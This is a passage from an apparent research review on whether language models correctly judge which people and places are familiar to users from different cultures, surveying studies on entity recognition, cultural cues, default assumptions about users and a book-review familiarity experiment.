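Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The World According to LLMs*, had models play Twenty Questions. One copy of a model knew the entity and answered yes, no or maybe, while another copy asked questions to try to guess it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or early 2025, on the 100 people from each continent whose Wikipedia pages were viewed most.

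| Origin of the person | Correct within 20 questions | Correct with up to 150 turns |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 45.0% | 78.8% |
| Europe | 43.8% | 76.8% |
| Asia | 26.5% | 72.8% |
| Africa | 21.3% | 77.8% |

With more turns, the models identified almost as many Africans as North Americans, so they must have known about many of the people they missed in the short game. The pattern also differed for foods, landmarks and other objects, where the models' success rate in the short game was highest for Africa, at 15.5 per cent.

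It makes sense for a player with no clues to try the most likely answers first, so the short game may partly measure whom a model expects an opponent to choose, as well as what the model knows. This expectation is a little closer than knowledge to a judgement about other people, but Lalai and colleagues did not tell the model where its opponent came from.

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested how well models recognise Arab and Western entities in a text. Their collection, CAMeL-2, contains 58,086 entities, including foods, places, authors and sports clubs, named in both Arabic and English. They inserted these names into passages based on social media posts and asked models to pick them out. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 80.7 per cent of Arab place names and 95.6 per cent of Western ones, a gap of 14.9 percentage points. In English it found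 98.6 and 99.9 per cent, a gap of 1.3 points.

Part of the difficulty is that some Arabic names are also ordinary words. The dish makloube, for example, shares its name with the Arabic word for "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning in either language. Naous and Xu used a large public collection of web pages to estimate how often each name appears in training text. Models did best with moderately frequent names, and their accuracy fell for Arab names that appear more than a million times, many of which are also common words. More text about a culture therefore doesn't always help a model recognise that culture's entities.

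These results suggest that a current model writing the Chennai summary will almost certainly know who Gore is and very probably know who Subbulakshmi is. If it handles either name badly for this reader, missing knowledge about that person is not the most likely explanation.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model that answers wrongly may still have the information. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, looked inside 18 open models for knowledge of mythology. They identified the figure who fills each of 27 roles, such as the sun god, in ten traditions, for a total of 270 entities.

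The researchers first trained a simple classifier to read an entity's culture from the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a sentence. At the best layer in each model, the classifier was right 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 60 per cent from the spelling of the names alone. The models averaged 67 per cent when choosing the right name from the ten figures who fill the same role, but only 26 per cent when they had to produce the name themselves. In every model, the most common result was that the classifier identified the culture but the model gave the wrong name.

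Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural differences but lose them when they answer. The size of that loss is harder to judge, because recognizing a name as Slavic is easier than recalling it from a description, for people as well as models, and the multiple-choice questions only partly remove this difference. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. The researchers followed a standard folklore index in counting Thor as the Norse "supreme sky god", although they note that Odin is the chief sky god.

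When a model summarises a text, the names are already in the text and the model only needs to recognise them. The 67 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to summarising than the 26 per cent figure, which matters more when a chatbot has to produce names itself.

Models can similarly fail to use what they know about a culture. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B recognised a taboo when asked about it directly, but broke it when a question only implied it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports a comparable gap for the user's own culture. Neither paper measured familiarity, but a model could also estimate correctly what the reader in Chennai knows and still not use that estimate in its answer.

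### Choosing Western examples

A model can also favour Western entities when it chooses what to mention. In *UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations*, Kumar and Mhatre (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name three examples of each of 44 kinds of entity. They scored the answers by how WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) the entities' countries of origin were. With no further instructions, the models' answers were 79.8 per cent WEIRD on average. The figure fell to 52.5 per cent when the prompt asked for demographically diverse examples and told the model to think about how to avoid bias.

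A model can be biased in which entities it chooses without misjudging what users know. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone Al Gore as its example of an environmental campaigner, but explains who he is to readers in Chennai and not to readers in Ohio. Its choice of example is biased towards the United States, yet it may judge very well who is familiar to each reader. Another chatbot might give the Chennai reader the Indian singer Subbulakshmi as an example, then explain at length who she was. That example suits the reader's culture, but the chatbot underestimates what the reader knows.

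The two biases could still be related, since writers often pick examples they expect their readers to recognise. A model that names the Eiffel Tower may have learned to do so from texts written for Western readers. Kumar and Mhatre's prompts contained no information about the user, so their results can't show whether the models were guessing what the user would recognise or naming whatever came up most often in training.

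### Whether stored knowledge explains everything

A sceptic could accept these distinctions and still argue that epistemic prejudice is only stored-knowledge bias under another name:

1. Models learn how familiar an entity is from how often text mentions it.
2. Their training text mentions Western entities more than others.
3. They therefore overestimate how well people know Western entities and underestimate how well people know the rest.
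4. This error comes entirely from an uneven supply of text, like any other gap in what models know.

There is good evidence that how often something appears in a model's training text affects how popular the model judges it to be. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used the OLMo models, whose complete training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 entities appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). They asked the models which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. The larger model's ranking correlated with the counts at .80.

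The sample makes that figure look stronger than it is. For each of five types of entity, Mozafari and colleagues took the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent out of several thousand. These extremes are fairly easy to tell apart. Among the most frequent entities alone, the correlation was .51, and among the least frequent it was .31. Frequency may therefore separate famous people from obscure ones quite well but leave much unexplained about whether a reader knows Gore better than some other politician. The prompts also asked how popular an entity was without mentioning any country or audience.

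How often a fact appears in training text affects whether a model knows it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that each passage of training text adjusts the model slightly, so a fact's expected effect is proportional to how often it appears. A rare fact produces few adjustments, and later text can overwrite them.

A model might also use its own familiarity with an entity in place of the user's, as Nickerson argued people do. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a signal of this familiarity in twelve models. Using 1,440 real Polish entities and a set of invented ones, Brzezinka could tell from a model's activations, before it answered, whether an entity was real. In models adapted to Polish, the signal also rose with the entity's popularity, with average correlations between .28 and .57,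 but in the general-purpose Gemma and Qwen models the average correlations never exceeded .11. The experiment measured what the models recognise, which may differ from what Polish readers recognise. If a model relied on this signal to decide what to explain, its own knowledge would directly distort its estimate of what the user knows.

The premise about Western text is broadly true but doesn't predict errors well. Afolabi and colleagues note that Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin have ten to a thousand times fewer Wikipedia articles than better-resourced languages with as many speakers. Yet in the guessing game, page views and frequency in training text usually explained less than a tenth of the variation in how many questions a model needed. Tanwar and colleagues' results for India and China don't fit a simple Western advantage either.

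The sceptic's argument may therefore explain where some misjudgements come from, but it doesn't account for the difference between local fame and global frequency. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, rates how local a topic is on a five-point scale. One level covers things that most people in a single country recognise but few people abroad do, such as national politicians and media figures. *Global Entity Ranking Across Multiple Languages* (2017) ranked entities separately for each language, and put Morocco second in the Arabic ranking. An entity can be near the top for one audience and far down for another, so a single total can't represent its fame for both.

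In the invented example, where 90 per cent of Indian users and 10 per cent of US users know the Indian entities, a model that relied on one overall count would give both groups the same estimate. An estimate of 0.50 would be wrong by 0.40 for each group, and any other estimate would be further off for one of them. Adding more text about Subbulakshmi would not solve this. It might raise the estimate for everyone, which would help readers in Chennai but lead the model to omit explanations that readers in Ohio need.

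The sceptic can reply that training text shows more than how often a name appears. A newspaper in Chennai may mention Subbulakshmi without introducing her, while an American one explains who she was, and a model could use this difference to learn which readers know her. *CPopQA* (Jiang and Joshi, 2023) tested an early version of this ability by asking four models to rank holidays by their popularity in the United States and in the United Kingdom. It used 459 holidays from 58 countries and found that large models could produce such rankings. On this view, a model that misjudges what readers in Chennai know still has a gap in its stored knowledge, in this case about those readers.

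This reply is partly right, because an estimate of what people in Chennai know does depend on information about them. But accepting it means dropping the original claim that errors about familiarity are just errors about entities. A quiz about Gore would not reveal a gap in what the model knows about readers in Chennai, and more articles about his career might not fill that gap. The reply also doesn't cover a model that assumes the reader is American, or one that estimates well but doesn't use the estimate.

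### The swap test

Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by changing either the user or the entity while keeping the other fixed. To change the user, they give the model the same article and request twice, once with an address in Chennai and once with an address in Ohio. The model's knowledge of Gore is the same both times, so that knowledge alone can't explain any difference in its estimates of how familiar the two users are with him.

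Since a different estimate may be correct, the researchers need to compare the change in the estimate with the change in actual familiarity. For users from groups A and B, with *q* again the model's estimate and *s* the true share who know the entity,

difference in error = (*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) − (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>).

The invented figures give these results when A is the Indian group and B the US group.

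| Entities | Change in the model's estimate | Change in the true share | Difference in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | +0.55 | +0.80 | −0.25 |
| American | −0.62 | −0.30 | −0.32 |

This imaginary model adjusts in the right direction both times. When the user is Indian, it raises its estimate too little for Indian entities and lowers it about twice as much as it should for American ones.

If the model gives the same estimate for both users, the error still differs between them, but the estimate could come from how often text mentions Gore. The model's knowledge of Gore would then explain the number, but not why it was the same for both users. The model either missed the cue or failed to take it into account.

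The entity swap keeps the user in Chennai and replaces Gore with a politician known to as many people there. Suppose the true share is 0.60 for both Gore and a regional Indian politician, but the model estimates 0.90 for Gore and 0.40 for the regional politician. Since the user is the same, the difference must be related to the entities. The model's training data may contain more about Gore, or the model may underestimate how closely people in Chennai follow regional politics.

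Repeating the entity swap with other users helps distinguish these explanations. If the model overestimates familiarity with Gore and underestimates familiarity with the Indian politician by the same amounts for all users, the cause is probably how often each politician appears in text. If it does so only for users it takes to be Indian, the cause is more likely an assumption about Indians.

The user swap works only if the cue doesn't change what the model can recall about the entity, so researchers should use the same language for both requests. Romanou and colleagues found that four leading models answered questions about regional facts more accurately in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 percentage points. If one user wrote in Tamil and the other in English, the model might recall more about Subbulakshmi for the first user and also judge that user differently.

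Even an address could slightly affect recall, since the word "Chennai" might make it easier for the model to recall a Carnatic singer. Researchers can check by leaving each address in the prompt and asking the model who Subbulakshmi was. If it answers equally well with both addresses but estimates the users' familiarity differently, better recall probably doesn't explain the difference. They would need to run each version many times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

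## How a model infers a user's culture, and whether it uses the inference

The swap test gives a model an address in Chennai or Ohio, but most people who ask for a summary don't include one. The model then has to rely on other *cultural cues*, meaning any details in a conversation that suggest where a user comes from, such as a name, a language, a shop or a phone number. These cues feed into the *user model*, which is what a language model infers about the person it is answering, stated or not. Researchers have tested what models infer from particular cues and whether the inference changes their answers. Most of these experiments concern recommendations, advice and units of measurement, so they give only indirect evidence of how models judge what is familiar to a user.

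### Names

A chatbot may have a user's name and little else. The name is the most common entry in the notes that chatbots keep about users, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Pawar and colleagues tested how much a first name alone changes a model's suggestions. They took 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, from a dataset of Facebook users. They told models "My name is ..." and asked for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions, always in English. They mainly tested versions of Llama, Aya, DeepSeek and Mistral-Nemo, and ran a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

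Another language model judged whether each answer leaned towards a particular culture, and it was right 95 per cent of the time on a sample of 300 answers that two people had labelled. The effect of a name was then

name effect = share of answers leaning towards the name's culture − share leaning towards that culture when the prompt contains no name.

The subtraction matters because the models often suggested Japanese and Indian things whatever the user's name. If 10 per cent of answers favoured Indian culture when no name was given and 35 per cent did so for a user called Lakshmi, the name effect would be 0.25.

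Korean and Russian names had the largest effects in Llama, at about 0.4 to 0.5, and Indian and Japanese names also had strong effects. With Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, some models scored below zero, meaning they suggested things from those countries less often than when given no name. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models had not learned strong associations between these names and their cultures. Another possible reason is that many popular names in those countries are also common elsewhere, so a user called Maria, for example, could be Filipino, Brazilian or Spanish.

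Names are therefore likely to mislead models about some users more than others. A model is more likely to take an American called Lakshmi for someone from India than to take an American called Maria for a Filipino. A Filipino called Maria has the opposite problem, since her name may do little to shift the model from its default. Pawar and colleagues measured only suggestions, however, and a model that suggests a sari to Lakshmi may not assume that she knows who M. S. Subbulakshmi was.

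### What the conversation is about

Longer conversations offer more evidence, though it may be less revealing than it looks. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used 34,532 real English conversations between chatbots and people who had reported details such as their age, ethnicity and religion. Some conversations came from participants in 75 countries, and the rest from participants in India and the United States.

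Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to infer seven characteristics of the users in the 75-country collection. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity, it scored 68.4, while always guessing the largest group would have scored 73.2. The result suggests that ordinary conversations often reveal little about a user's background, though country was not one of the seven characteristics and might be easier to infer.

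They also added questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the ends of the conversations, and compared the answers of three smaller models. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged about $360. The recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's background did. For instance, whether the user had been discussing a job search or a trip mattered more than their age. Topics were also partly proxies for background.

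A topic can be good evidence of what someone knows even when it is poor evidence of where they live. A user who asks about cafés in Pondicherry, a coastal city south of Chennai, may live nearby or be planning a holiday. But someone who has spent an hour asking about Carnatic music has very probably heard of the singer Subbulakshmi, wherever they come from. If a model's estimates of what a user knows depend on the topic, as its salary advice does, they could sometimes be more accurate than estimates based on nationality.

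### What a model assumes without cues

When nothing in the conversation points to a place, a model may still have a default about the user, which is an assumption about the person asking, such as where they live. It may also, or instead, have a default about the subject, which is the country it tends to discuss when nobody has named one. A model that assumes the reader in Chennai is American has a default about the user, and this could directly cause it to leave Al Gore unexplained.

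*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested requests whose best answer depends on the user, such as one for reliable mobile carriers. Four models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-3.5-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5) received each request alone, with an earlier chat that contained indirect clues, and with the relevant fact stated outright. The table shows the average percentage of answers that suited the user.

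| Information given to the model | Requests that depend on location | Requests that depend on religion |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 9.8 | 24.7 |
| The request and an earlier chat with indirect clues | 82.6 | 54.7 |
| The request and the stated fact | 99.7 | 99.7 |

When the models were given only the request, most answers about location assumed that the user was in the United States or another Western country, without noting that the answer depended on the country or asking where the user lived. The 9.8 per cent figure reflects the mix of countries that Okite and colleagues chose, so it doesn't show how often models place real users in the wrong country.

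The earlier chat helped much less when the model had to find it among others. Across all kinds of request, Qwen's accuracy was 74.4 per cent when it saw only the relevant chat, 60.3 per cent with a history of five chats, and 47.5 per cent with 200. With no history, it was 46.1 per cent. Okite and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing relevant chats that had little in common with the request. Still, a user in Chennai who mentioned a local shop months ago may get the same summary as a user with no chat history.

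Models follow a different pattern when they choose which country to write about. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) put 1,320 open questions, such as what traditional dances exist, to eight models in 24 languages. They left the place blank and told the model to choose one. Depending on the model, 43 to 78 per cent of answers named a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, Japan and the United States came up most often, and Japan ranked first or tied for first in six of the eight models. In English, Japan came up 2,893 times over 10,560 questions.

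The models were prompted to pick a place, and they often picked Japan. This doesn't show that they inferred their English-speaking users were Japanese. A model could describe a Japanese dance to the reader in Chennai and still explain every unfamiliar term.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared open models at different stages of training, in English only. Models that had learned only to predict text spread their answers more evenly across countries. The concentration on Japan and the United States appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The experiment didn't test whether default assumptions about users arise at the same stage. If they do, the mix of text on the web would not fully explain them.

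Some defaults that look American may match a model's picture of Americans better than they match actual Americans. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) describes a test in which four models rated how appropriate people's behaviour was in 150 scenarios. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with real survey answers from 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness. A model that writes for an imagined American could similarly misjudge what real Americans know.

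A model's own survey answers can also be closer to one country than to others. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered survey questions without any instruction about culture, and both models' answers were closest to the United States out of six countries. These answers don't show which country the models assume the user is from, or which country they would choose as an example.

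### Language as a cue

The language of a request can reveal a lot about the user's culture or almost nothing, depending on the language. *Location Not Found* (2026) describes a test whose questions have different correct answers in different places, with the language of the question as the only cue to which place the user means. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that 83 per cent of answers in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, named a country where the language is official, compared with 31 per cent in English.

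If a reader in Chennai wrote a request in Tamil, the language would narrow down their likely background considerably, although Tamil is also an official language in Sri Lanka and Singapore. The same person writing in English could be from almost anywhere. Many educated Indians use English for work, so the users most likely to paste in a long English article may also be among those whose culture is hardest to infer.

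### Naming the country and choosing the unit

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tests separately whether a model infers a user's culture and whether it acts on that inference. Its dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 English conversations between a user and a chatbot. Matching conversations share a topic but contain cues that point to different countries, drawn from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The user then asks about a picture, for example what temperature it shows. The answer should be in Celsius for a user in France and in Fahrenheit for a user in the United States.

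The researchers varied the strength of the cues in six steps:

1. The user asks the question with no earlier conversation.
2. A conversation comes first, but with neutral phrases such as "an online platform" where cues could go.
3. The conversation stops after one cue, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac.
4. It stops after two cues, the other being, for example, a phone number in the French format.
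5. The whole conversation appears, with both cues.
6. The neutral conversation appears with a statement such as "I am from France".

At each step, the models had to name the user's country and answer the question about the picture with a number and a unit. The researchers scored only the unit in the answer. Because the question relied on a picture, its wording didn't suggest a unit.

The main results cover the 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price, for which each country has a standard unit. In the neutral conversation, the models almost never named the right country. They still chose the right unit in roughly 30 to 60 per cent of cases, because a guess among a few plausible units is often right. A single cue raised accuracy on the country to about 80 per cent, but accuracy on the unit rose much more slowly. With two cues, the models almost always named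 the right country but still often chose the wrong unit. Stating the country outright narrowed the gap for every model except Llama 3.2, which seemed unable to connect countries with their units.

People who had lived in the relevant countries chose a suitable unit more than 85 per cent of the time on the same task, so unclear cues don't explain the gap. The prompt also asked the models to answer in line with the user's cultural background. A normal request for a summary contains no such instruction, so models may use what they infer even less in everyday conversations. However, the experiment used fairly small or fast models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-VL-32B, and the strongest current models might do better.

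The models were also asked questions with no earlier conversation. They mostly replied that the user's country was unknown, and when they did name one, it was most often the United States. Qwen3-VL-32B was an extreme case and named the United States 94 per cent of the time. But the models preferred metric units, which Americans rarely use, and gave prices almost entirely in dollars, so no single imagined user fits all of these answers. One likely influence is how often each unit appears in text. In a large collection of web text, the researchers found "USD" about twice as often as all the other currencies they tested combined.

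A model can therefore reply "unknown" when asked where a user is from and still write an answer that suits some users better than others. The same could happen with names. If researchers ask a model where the reader in Chennai lives and it replies "unknown", they can't conclude that its summary makes no assumption about the reader.

### Averaging over possible backgrounds

Ideally, a model that is unsure about a user's background would weigh up the possibilities. The CAPRI researchers express this as

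P(*y* | *X*) = Σ<sub>*B*</sub> P(*y* | *X*, *B*) × P(*B* | *X*).

Here *X* is the conversation, *B* is a possible background and *y* is a possible answer. For each background, the model multiplies the probability that the answer would be right for a user with that background by the probability that the user has it. It then adds up the results. If the conversation makes it 80 per cent likely that the user is Indian and 20 per cent likely that they are American, Celsius gets a probability of 0.80 and Fahrenheit 0.20. The researchers offer the formula as an ideal and did not test whether models carry out this calculation.

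The same formula works for familiarity. With the true shares from the invented example of Indian and US users, the estimates for a user who is 80 per cent likely to be Indian should be

- American entities: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.66
- Indian entities: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

Uncertainty about where the user comes from is a reason to explain more. If the model again adds a gloss below 0.80, it will explain both Gore and Subbulakshmi. It would have left Subbulakshmi unexplained if it had simply treated the user as Indian, and Gore if it had treated the user as American.

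The comparison with units is limited because CAPRI measures only whether models choose the right units of measurement, not how well they judge familiarity. Nearly everyone in France uses Celsius, so once a model has the right country, it only has to recall that fact. To judge whether people in Chennai know Gore, it has to estimate what share of them do, which is the third of the four steps needed to suit a summary to its reader. A model could get every unit right and still estimate that share badly.

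The researchers also tested expressions on which people within a country disagree, such as whether to describe a picture with "afternoon" or "evening", or with "few" or "some". These resemble familiarity more closely, because people in a country may tend towards one answer without all sharing it. The models' answers for different countries diverged more as the conversation included more cues. But stating the user's country in an otherwise neutral conversation changed only 2.6 to 8.6 per cent of answers on average, depending on the model. Because there is no correct answer, it is unclear whether the models changed their answers too little or the countries don't differ much.

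### Reasoning step by step

Models chose the right unit much more often when they reasoned before answering. Their usual reasoning already improved accuracy. When the researchers then told them to work out the user's background before choosing an answer, the best models chose the right unit about as often as they had named the right country, or more often. The gap between naming the country and choosing the unit nearly closed for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the larger Qwen and Gemma models, but stayed considerably wider for the smaller ones.

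The larger models evidently had both pieces of information, the user's country and its units, but often failed to combine them when answering directly. A similar instruction might help with summaries: the model could first write down that the reader is probably in southern India, then consider which names need explaining. Whether that would improve its glosses depends on how well it estimates how many readers there know each name. If it greatly underestimates how many people in Chennai know who Gore is, reasoning more carefully about the reader's country could lead it to explain him unnecessarily.

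### Claims about users that the evidence does not support

Models may also infer too much. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and asked them to write something personal, such as a dating profile or a description of the user's flat. For example, a model might learn that the user is a software engineer, went rock climbing at the weekend and has a cat that knocked over a coffee. It might then write that the user has a modern, minimalist flat and is probably single.

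Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, sorted 143,616 such claims into four categories. *Grounded* claims repeat what the user said, and *reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further. *Stereotype* claims rely on what people in a group are supposed to be like, and *fabricated* claims have no basis. A human annotator chose the same category for 89.8 per cent of a sample of 400 claims. Stereotype and fabricated claims together made up 35 to 49 per cent of each model's total. Most of these were fabricated, and stereotypes were about a tenth of all claims.

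Much of this comes from the tasks themselves. Describing a stranger's flat from three facts requires invention, and 57.8 per cent of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported, compared with 27.0 per cent when the task was to choose a birthday present. When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer and on what evidence, only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the inferences were incorrect. The models were evidently much more careful when asked about evidence than when doing these tasks.

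Writing a summary doesn't require a model to invent anything about the reader. Wrong guesses are a greater risk when a chatbot stores them. In a small trial with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. One profile still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt had told the models to keep earlier entries, which partly explains the growth.

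None of this work dealt with culture, but the same process could affect what a model assumes a user already knows. Suppose a user mentions living in Chennai, and the chatbot stores the guess that they grew up with Carnatic music. If the user moved there from Delhi last year and has no interest in music, the chatbot might keep mentioning Subbulakshmi in its summaries without explaining who she was.

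### Belief about a user and use of the belief

A model could infer something about a user without the inference affecting what it writes. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect using causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing influences another through something in between. They measured how information about a user changed a model's internal representation of that user, then what effect that change had. They report that the representation had a causal effect in every model they tested. This shows that a model's representation of a user can influence its answers, but not that it does so for every kind of request.

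In 2026 an independent researcher compared what GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 inferred about users with the advice they gave. Several comparisons found no difference. In stories, the models gave characters called José an income of about $42,000 and characters called Wei about $111,000. But when users called José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for all four. Signing a request "Emily" or "Michael" made no difference to the advice. All 40 responses to users with chest symptoms told them to take the symptoms seriously, whatever their name.

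The models may have made no inference from a name alone, so the researcher also tested two users whose backgrounds emerged over several messages. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary. Gemini inferred a difference in wealth but hardly used it. It recommended salaries of about $147,500 to the first user and $145,000 to the second, but later estimated that the first earned roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second about $85,000.

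Requests about taste gave a different result. A user who included emojis and exclamation marks when asking for a book was more likely to get romances, while one who asked bluntly was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. When asked, the models said the user who wrote with emojis was probably a woman. Gender may not fully explain the difference, because the emojis could also have affected the recommendations directly by making the request seem more light-hearted.

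These tests were informal, used few prompts, and concerned income and gender more than culture. The researcher tentatively suggests that later training discourages models from using a person's identity where that would look like discrimination, as with salaries, but not where it looks like personalisation, as with books. Explaining Gore to a reader in Chennai could fall on either side. Like a book recommendation, it is a small adjustment to suit the reader, but it also treats someone differently because of where they seem to come from. A model trained to avoid such differences might correctly infer that the reader is Indian and still write the same summary it would have written for someone in Ohio.

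## Tests of whether models judge familiarity correctly

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared models' judgments of which entities people in different countries know with what those people actually know. In the closest study, readers in three countries marked what they found hard to follow in book reviews, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted what they would mark.

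Two other papers each contain part of the missing experiment. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports that models' familiarity ratings for English words agree fairly well with people's, but it covers ordinary words such as "bicycle" and uses a single set of human ratings. *CARE* (2025) describes asking native speakers whether they knew the answers to questions about their own culture, but it compares their responses with what models know rather than with what models think people know.

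### Fifty readers and 57 book reviews

For *Reading between the Lines*, Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 people online (8 from India, 22 from Mexico and 20 from the United States). The participants read English reviews from Goodreads and highlighted anything they found unfamiliar or hard to understand. The 57 reviews covered 25 American, 18 Indian and 14 Ethiopian books.

Participants in the main study did not have to say whether a passage was unfamiliar because of their cultural background. The researchers had asked for this in an early trial, but participants found it difficult to generalise about their own culture. Instead, GPT-4o later sorted the highlighted passages into cultural and non-cultural ones. Two people checked a sample of its labels, and the researchers estimated an error rate of roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

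Readers marked nothing in 51 per cent of 611 readings and marked something as culturally difficult in 33 per cent. At least one reader found something culturally difficult in 83 per cent of the reviews. (The paper gives this as 50 of 60 reviews, although it describes the set as 57.) The 33 per cent figure is the better guide to one person's experience, because the 83 per cent figure rises as more readers are added.

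Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary reviews. GPT-4o picked the famous authors whose books the reviews discussed, and an older model, GPT-3.5, searched the reviews for culture-specific items. The researchers then sampled only reviews in which GPT-3.5 had labelled something as unfamiliar to the readers.

Saha and colleagues' averages for each group show that readers had more trouble with reviews of books from the other country.

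| Readers | Readings of reviews of US books with a culturally difficult item | Readings of reviews of Indian books with a culturally difficult item |
|---|---|---|
| India | 48% | 34% |
| United States | 33% | 41% |
| Mexico | 39% | 38% |

The differences are smaller than one might expect, and readers often had trouble with books from their own country. Some US readers, for example, marked Muir Woods, a forest in California. But some of the marked items do reflect clear cultural differences. Indian readers' most frequently marked passages included mentions of Al Gore's new movie and Hemingway's "Lost Generation". US readers marked the Hindi film *3 Idiots*, and both US and Mexican readers marked a reviewer's claim to be a "topper from engineering institute" ("topper" is an Indian term for a student with the best results).

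GPT-4o labelled that last phrase non-cultural, though the researchers describe it as a colloquial term common in India. Some Indian readers marked "curmudgeon", which GPT-4o labelled cultural. These labels determined which items counted as correct answers when the researchers tested GPT-4o's predictions.

### Precision and recall

For the predictions, GPT-4o received each review with a description of a well-educated reader who had grown up in a city in India, Mexico or the United States and liked either fiction or non-fiction. It had to list the items this reader might find hard because of their cultural background, rate how familiar each item was to people from that background, and explain each item in 20 words or fewer. The published scores cover only the list.

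*Precision* is the share of the items on the model's list that readers also marked. *Recall* is the share of the items readers marked that the model listed. Suppose Indian readers marked 20 culturally difficult items in a set of reviews and the model listed 26, of which 13 were among the readers' 20. Then

- precision = 13 ÷ 26 = 0.50
- recall = 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65.

GPT-4o's real scores were almost the same, at about 0.49 and 0.65. About half of what it listed matched nothing the relevant readers had marked as culturally difficult, and it missed about a third of what they had marked.

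There were too few readers to show that the 13 unmatched items, where the model predicted trouble but readers reported none, were under-attribution, or that the 7 missed items were over-attribution. The number of reviews each person read implies fewer than four readers per country for each review. Suppose 30 per cent of comparable Indians don't know a certain name. The chance that four readers all know it is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 0.24, so about a quarter of the time the model would be right to list the name and still lose precision.

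Recall has a similar problem. If only 10 per cent of Indians don't know a name, the chance that at least one of four readers marks it is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 0.34. A model that left the name off its list because most Indians know it would have judged the group well, but it would lose recall if any reader marked the name. The researchers also scored fiction and non-fiction readers separately, which left even fewer people in each group.

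GPT-4o's lists look better when the results are pooled across countries. Saha and colleagues found that 83 per cent of all its items matched something that a reader in at least one country had found difficult, and 60 per cent matched something difficult for cultural reasons. Some of the apparent false alarms must therefore be items that were hard for readers in a different country, and others were hard for reasons that GPT-4o later labelled non-cultural.

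Readers from the same country also disagreed about what was hard. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.02 among Indian readers, 0.06 among Mexican readers and 0 among US readers for individual passages. For culturally difficult passages alone, it rose to 0.14, 0.14 and 0.11. A reader's country is therefore only a weak guide to which cultural items they will find hard, and a model given little more than the country can't accurately predict one reader's marks.

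### Similar scores in three countries

GPT-4o's recall was about the same for all three countries. Its scores were broadly similar for readers with different tastes in books, apart from a drop for US readers of non-fiction. Saha and colleagues conclude that it performed equitably but not very well. This is the most direct evidence on epistemic prejudice, and it counts against a large effect. If GPT-4o had assumed that everyone knows what Americans know, it should have missed far more of the items that Indian readers marked.

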